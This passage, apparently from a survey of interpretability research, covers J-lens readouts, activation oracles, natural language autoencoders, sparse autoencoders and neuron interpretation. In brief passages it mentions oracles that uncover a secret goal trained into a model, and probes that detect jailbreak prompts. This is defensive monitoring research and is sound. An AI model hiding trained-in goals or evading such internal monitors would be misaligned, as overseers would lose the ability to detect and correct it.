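A word that appears in the lens may not matter for the task either. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages and replaced the language's name with another in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named French as the passage's language, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in each case.

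Conversely, the model correctly continued a text whose lines all broke at about the same width, although no character counts appeared in the lens. The counts did appear when the model was asked how long a line was.

Removing the J-space had similarly uneven effects. The researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position across a range of layers, sparing the words that the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

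The swaps are good evidence that models store some intermediate results in a form that several later computations can use, but they are far from reliable. In a broader test of the same swaps, covering 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 trials succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the directions for number tokens do not match how the model represents those numbers.

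*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives some independent support. Its author reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and accepted that there is a shared "cognitive space" for intermediate results, but was less convinced by some detailed claims about the space's properties. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. The two systems differ most in how they work physically. The brain is thought to broadcast information through recurrent loops, whereas a transformer passes it through its layers once for each token.

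### Asking a second model to describe an activation

A lens returns single tokens, which can be hard to interpret. In LatentQA, researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one training example, the activations come from a conversation in which the user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions such paradoxes. Researchers know this answer because it follows from the user's request.

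*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this method to a wider range of training tasks. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which are inserted into the oracle's residual stream at placeholder tokens in its prompt. Besides question-and-answer data, its training includes classification tasks and predicting the text just before or after the point where an activation came from. Each addition improved performance on unfamiliar tasks. In a demonstration, an oracle revealed a secret word and a goal that researchers had trained into another model.

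An oracle can answer correctly without having read what the other model was computing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one such shortcut, text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that. For example, if the text describes an obvious trap and the question is whether the model has recognised it, the oracle could reconstruct the text, recognise the trap itself and answer yes, even if the model had missed it. The paper introduces AObench, a set of tests designed to make this shortcut less useful. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates another weakness, blind spots for particular concepts, by training oracles in the same way on activations from different versions of one model.

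Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%. The oracles also invented answers. When asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Asking a question makes invented answers more likely because the question suggests what a plausible answer would look like.

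Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, does not need questions or known answers. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$, and the reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat h(z)$. Training reduces the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

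The two models start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. Without this step, some verbalisers degenerated into garbled text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers score reconstructions on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The score rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the first step to 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

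### How a readable account can be false

The training objective rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. The two models could therefore develop a private code in which words lose their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstruction scores dropped only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

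False statements were a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser generated the false claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean chronicle. Claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. False claims can persist because naming the wrong Korean chronicle still steers the reconstructor towards Korean history. When the researchers deleted individual claims, deleting a true one damaged the reconstruction most on average, but deleting a false one on a related subject did more damage than deleting an irrelevant one.

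The researchers also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the references to a rabbit into references to a mouse. They then rebuilt an activation from the original descriptions and another from the edited ones, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. In about half of the attempts, the model wrote a line about a mouse or a house instead.

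Sometimes there is evidence outside the model as well. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

We can check a verbal readout's description of the input against the input itself, but we have no text to check when the readout describes something the model silently suspected. The measured error rates don't cover such claims either. Verbal readouts are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a single description is weak evidence on its own.

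### The parts that stay dark

A reliable reading of a system's internal state makes the system translucent. Readings are most convincing when changing the state changes the output to match. Changing the unspoken "spider" does this, and changing the planned "rabbit" does it about half the time. Even an accurate probe does not meet this standard until someone intervenes on what it detects.

The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in a model's activations, and readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. They also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. A well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it, as the line breaks did.

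A reading shows a network's state, but the computation that produced that state may remain unknown. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. This reveals the order of the steps, but not how the network added 4 and 17.

The lens also does not show how concepts relate, so a person who reads "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess how they fit together. Many concepts have no single token. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, appears as two separate words. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by learning a dictionary of features from the activations, but someone then has to work out what each feature means.

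## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would have a single meaning, which many neurons appeared to lack.

### Why neurons seemed to be the wrong unit

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. When such a neuron is active, a researcher can't tell which of its meanings applies without checking other neurons. Suppressing the neuron to remove one meaning would also disturb the others.

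Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition. A language model can use far more features than it has neurons, but most features are absent from any given text. The network can store many more features if their directions overlap, with each feature involving many neurons and each neuron taking part in many features.

Two features don't interfere if their directions are perpendicular. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular.

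### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store three features in a space with only two dimensions. It can use three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The dot product of any two of the feature vectors is −0.5. The network stores a set of active features by adding their vectors and reads each feature by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's vector.

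If only feature 1 is active, the sum is (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the readouts into 1, 0 and 0, the correct feature values.

If features 1 and 2 are both active, their vectors sum to (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU removes the −1, but it cannot restore the other two to 1. If all three features are active, their vectors sum to zero, the same result as when none are active.

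The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that activate any feature activate more than one. If each is active on half the inputs, the figure is 57%.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

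$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. When features were often active, the network stored only the most important ones and gave each its own dimension. When features were sparser, it stored more of them, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in shapes such as pentagons. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, a triangle is the best arrangement. Without the ReLU, the network never benefited from storing more features than it had dimensions.

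The researchers built the data in these experiments from sparse features, and the results show that training on such data can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results applied to real networks, and by late 2026 some researchers were arguing that superposition had been a misinterpretation.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and that each predict a different next token. If the neuron switches on only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and splits its prediction among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for A or B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and its loss is about 0.69. Training therefore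 favours the neuron with two meanings. After failing to train networks whose neurons were all interpretable, the researchers turned to extracting features from ordinary networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the triangle example, the vector (0.5, 0.87) equals $d_1 + d_2$. It also equals $2d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3$, because the three directions add up to zero. Only the first sum uses fewer than three features. Someone who knows the directions and assumes that few features are active can therefore recover the strengths that the simple readout lost. In a real network, nobody knows the directions beforehand, so an SAE has to learn them as well.

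An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder calculates how active each feature is. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, feature $i$ has the activation

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $x$ is now the model's activation vector. The encoder vector $e_i$ detects the feature, and a negative constant $b_i$ acts as a threshold that screens out weak interference. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from a constant vector $c$ and the $F$ feature directions $d_i$:

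$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$F$ is usually many times larger than the number of dimensions. Training adjusts the vectors and constants to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\right]$$

The first term, the reconstruction error, makes the dictionary account for what is in the activation. This term alone is not enough, because an SAE with two features for every coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values, could rebuild any activation perfectly without explaining anything. The second term penalises feature activity, so the SAE has to describe each activation with few features. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by halving all its feature activations and doubling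 the lengths of its directions.

The triangle also illustrates two side effects of the penalty. Suppose the activation is $d_1 + d_2$ and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The loss is lowest when both features are 0.9 instead of their true value of 1, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. If the dictionary also contains a fourth direction along (0.5, 0.87), one feature can replace the two, and the loss falls by about half. Training may therefore produce a feature for the combination if two features often occur together.

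Many later SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest feature activations for each input. This avoids the shrinkage, but combining features into one still frees up a place among the $k$.

### What Anthropic found in 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

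One of the researchers rated the readability of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The typical neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The typical feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. These are one person's judgements, though automated ratings by Claude were also higher for the features. When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides.

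Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

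Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it to a negative value on code with an error, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the error.

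These experiments are good evidence that the directions affect behaviour in ways that fit their labels. They show less about what the features do at ordinary strengths, because the researchers set them to several times their normal maximum. The labels also fit strong activations better than weak ones. For instance, the bridge feature activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also compares the features with neurons. In the smallest dictionary, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. In random samples, the features were considerably easier to interpret than the neurons.

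### Dead, split and absorbed features

Larger dictionaries wasted more of their capacity on dead features, which Templeton and colleagues defined as those never active in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with only about 12 million working features.

A feature may also split into several narrower ones when the dictionary grows. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Splitting can reveal distinctions that researchers had not thought to look for. In the one-layer model, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three. Two mainly covered letters and digits, and the third, unexpectedly, responded to base64 strings that encoded readable text. But splitting also means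 that the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, so an SAE can't establish how many concepts a model has.

Absorption is more troublesome for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Activating both on "short" would increase the sparsity penalty, so training can fold the "begins with S" information into the direction for "short", and the general feature then doesn't activate on that word. Its label still looks right on most examples, but the feature misses some words that nobody would predict from the label.

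Other concepts have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that were rarer in the text were less likely to have their own feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features. The SAE may still capture such a concept by combining broader features, much as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

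The three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers sometimes express this error as lost compute, by estimating how much less training would make a model predict text as badly as the original model does when its activations are replaced with the dictionary's reconstruction. The unexplained variance may not be just noise, and a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on it.

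### Readable features from random networks

An untrained network has learned nothing, so a good test of an interpretability method should produce low scores on one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers.

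A language model scored the features automatically. It read texts on which a feature was active and wrote an explanation, then used that explanation to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in texts it was shown. In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

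Random networks can do well on this test because they still convert each token into a consistent vector. An SAE can learn a feature that is active only on the token "file", which is very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

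Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many single-token features and could make little sense of the others. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found a clear gap in scores for their smallest models, which narrowed as the models grew. The random-network result is a serious problem for claims that rest on average readability scores. It matters less for the code-error feature, because the evidence for it includes interventions on the model's behaviour.

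*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from known features. There were 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but the share of true features they found depended heavily on the SAE's design. Three types found only 7–9%, nearly all of them common features, while TopK found 43%. In an easier version where all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9%.

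The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well on two other standard tests. They were still partly trained, however. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. The experiment is stronger evidence against the tests than against SAE features as a whole. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows theoretically that separate training runs also tend to produce different dictionaries.

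### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

Neel Nanda recalls in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 investigating SAEs. The team then tested whether SAEs were better than simpler tools at a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*.

The researchers trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Some of the 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. Others contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as its word count. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

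The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on this test. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data than one that can use every number in the activation.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream did better on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC over 0.999. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

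This was partly because the SAEs had discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activation, or 0.04 lower with the SAEs trained on chat. Smith and colleagues could not determine whether better SAEs would solve the problem. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts that no small set of features captures, or the SAEs may have failed to learn the right features.

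One task was not enough for DeepMind's team to change course, but other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe, across many datasets. The SAE probes did worse on average, even in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce data or wrong labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that they repeatedly found promising results for SAEs, but that the advantage disappeared once they tried harder to find a good alternative. DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

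Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) that these tests use SAEs for the wrong kind of task. Unlike probes, SAEs need neither a known concept nor labelled examples, so they are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought of, such as an unexpected pattern in health records that predicts an illness.

DeepMind's own experiment offers some support for this view. While preparing the data, the team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. The team corrected such flaws before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without SAEs, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most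 strongly.

The negative results are strong evidence against using current SAEs in place of probes when labelled examples exist. They are much weaker evidence about exploratory work, where success is harder to measure.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

Like a lens, an SAE shows a state and not the computation behind it. A transcoder is a variant that imitates an MLP layer. It reads the layer's input $x$ and tries to predict the layer's output:

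$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature now connects a pattern in the input to an effect on the output, so researchers can follow a chain of features from layer to layer. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the outputs of several later layers as well. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues changed features from a cross-layer transcoder.

A crosscoder uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at several places, and each feature has a separate direction for each place. If a concept persists through ten layers, a crosscoder can represent it as one feature, whereas separate SAEs for each layer would represent it ten times. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two models together, such as a model before and after further training, to look for features that only one of them has. Both variants still approximate the original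 activations with a sparse dictionary, and Smith and colleagues extend their doubts about SAEs to them.

### What sparse autoencoders are used for in 2026

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as widely used and finds that they can work with substantially less training data than is customary, which would make them cheaper to train. However, even if an SAE performs well, another training run might not find the same features.

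Anthropic's researchers still use SAEs to explore and steer models. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will steer behaviour. The June edition calls SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that works with averages over a whole conversation turn. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is more reserved. It says one reason for developing verbal readouts is that tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves".

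Other applications are further from the original goal of understanding models. *Latent Terms* (2026) applies SAEs to search systems that represent documents as vectors, and extracts a vocabulary that ordinary keyword search can use. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses SAE features to help train models to follow instructions with less data. *SAEPO* (2026) uses them in reinforcement learning to estimate which tokens in an answer contributed to its success, which only requires the features to be sparse and informative, not interpretable by people.

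## Whether individual neurons can be understood directly

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed unreadable. In 2026, several groups looked at neurons again and concluded that this judgement had been too pessimistic. There is now good evidence that short descriptions fit most neurons fairly well. This is easy to confuse with the claims that a model relies on only a few of its neurons at a time and that people can understand a network by reading its neurons. How few neurons a model relies on depends on the task and on how researchers count, and nobody has come close to understanding a large language model neuron by neuron.

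### The low scores of 2023

Doubts about whether individual neurons can be understood go back at least to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also cites a 2020 study in which Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns each.

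In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers scored the explanation by how closely the guesses matched the real activations. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

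A low score may mean that a neuron responds to unrelated things, or only that the explanation missed what its activations have in common. Cammarata describes a recent model's *Titanic* neuron, which appeared to have several unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool used to evaluate the neuron's activations missed this because it used only the preceding text.

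*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another way neurons can have several meanings without superposition. A network's features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with its neurons. For example, two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) fit into two neurons without interfering, but both activate the first neuron.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

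Researchers can study which neurons matter for a behaviour without first interpreting each one. Arora and colleagues did this in January 2026 with subject-verb agreement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have", not "has". They paired each sentence with another whose subject differed in number, which changed the correct verb.

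Their measure $m$ was the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, meaning here a chosen set of neurons, they left those neurons alone and set all the others to their average activation. The circuit's faithfulness was

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $m_{\text{none}}$ from a model with every neuron at its average. If these were 5 and 1, and the circuit alone gave 4.8, its faithfulness would be 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should destroy the model's preference for the right verb.

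Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage because they used the output of an MLP layer instead of the activations inside it. Each number in the output combines contributions from all the layer's neurons. When Arora and colleagues switched to the activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

They closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features with RelP, a better way of choosing which neurons to include. It gives a neuron with activation $v$ the score

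$$\text{score} = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two partner sentences, and the second factor is how much $m$ would change per unit of activation, for a small change. A neuron with a difference of 2 and a second factor of 0.3 would score 0.6. RelP calculates the second factor on a simplified version of the model that holds quantities such as the attention weights fixed at their values for the sentence being analyzed. The final tests used the original model.

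About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each position. In a separate test on cities, states and capitals, the researchers found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answers.

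Unlike SAE features, neurons need no extra training, and because they are parts of the model itself, they leave no reconstruction error. But the 200 neurons account for only one grammatical contrast in sentences built from four templates, with everything else the model needs to handle the sentence held at its average. Even when a circuit is small, researchers may still not be able to say what each neuron in it does.

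### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2023 scoring project, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In an October 2026 essay, he offers the "working hypothesis" that the field misread its best-known evidence for tangled neurons, including evidence he helped find.

Part of that evidence was the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his new reading that the neuron detects a V shape cats and cars share. This can be tested. If it is right, other V shapes should also activate the neuron, and cats and cars seen from angles that hide the V should not. The neuron would still not be a usable cat detector, because it also responds to cars.

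Another piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in the same network in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons in a way that let later layers recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network was not storing the car feature there. He knows of no other published circuit with this apparent structure.

His alternative explanation for most neurons with several meanings is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related, then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

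If superposition were the reason a neuron has several meanings, knowing one meaning would not help a researcher predict the others. With recursive generalization, a researcher can connect the meanings by following the neuron through training. This makes the neuron easier to explain, though not necessarily easier to use as a detector.

Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with the same size and training data but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

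The most informative result of this experiment is that the smallest versions of the network were not the most tangled. They should have been if networks tangled their features because they had too few neurons. This is good evidence that a flawed design, more than a shortage of neurons, made this network hard to read. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have much more to represent than an image classifier with 1,000 categories.

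### Nine in ten neuron poles

For language models, Cammarata's headline figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It counts neuron poles, because a neuron in a gated MLP can act in two opposite ways. Leaving out constants, its activation is

$$n = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}})\,(x \cdot w^{\text{up}})$$

where SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into nearly zero. The first factor therefore works as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. If the gate's dot product is 3 and the second factor is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the layer adds 5.7 times the neuron's output vector to the residual stream. If the second factor is −2, the layer subtracts the same amount. The positive and negative poles can respond to different texts, so Cammarata judges them separately.

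He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

These percentages depend on how much of a neuron's behaviour one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to "MAGA" hats and people connected with him. It is a matter of judgement whether these responses are part of the same function, and whether related idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata warns against treating the figure as precise, and says he included a number because early reviewers wanted one.

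The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress, because the 2023 figure came from a different model and a harder test, which required an explanation to predict activations token by token. A neuron with one main function can still fail that test if its description is too vague to predict how strongly the neuron will respond.

### Testing the descriptions

In November, Goodfire published more exact measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

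To find out what a neuron is for, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later ones used its output. They then grouped cases that worked in similar ways into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. One neuron whose main mode is for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

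AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When these estimates stood in for the neuron, they recovered 73% of the damage from switching it off, measured against the most that such a replacement could recover.
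- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The detection result is less impressive than it looks because telling a passage about Colorado from a random one takes much less precision than telling it from a passage about Utah. The rarity of strong activations also matters. Suppose a neuron activates strongly in one of 1,000 ordinary passages, and the judge misclassifies 5% of passages, whether or not they activate the neuron strongly. The judge would then flag about one passage correctly and about 50 wrongly.

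Tests that use simulation or newly written text are harder for a description to pass by accident. Simulation checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. Readability scores don't check this, and SAE features from random networks did well on them. New passages test the description on text that nobody used to write it.

All this applies mainly to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The stronger an activation, the more the model depended on it and the better the description fitted.

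### What a neuron adds to the stream

A description of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron does not contain the name.

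At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap applied the J-lens to neurons' output vectors to find which words each neuron makes more likely. They used the results to re-examine three objections to studying neurons.

The best-known objection is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. For example, a neuron's output vector could promote both "John" and "purple" whenever the neuron was active. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron passes the test, but its activation alone doesn't reveal whether the text is about passwords or scripture. The J-lens could also miss a second concept that no single token expresses.

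Other researchers had objected that the same direction may mean different things in different layers. One reason to think so was that the logit lens works poorly in early layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving a neuron's output from one layer to another. The output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would let researchers compare neurons throughout a model without translating between layers.

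The third objection was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The researchers partly agreed, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

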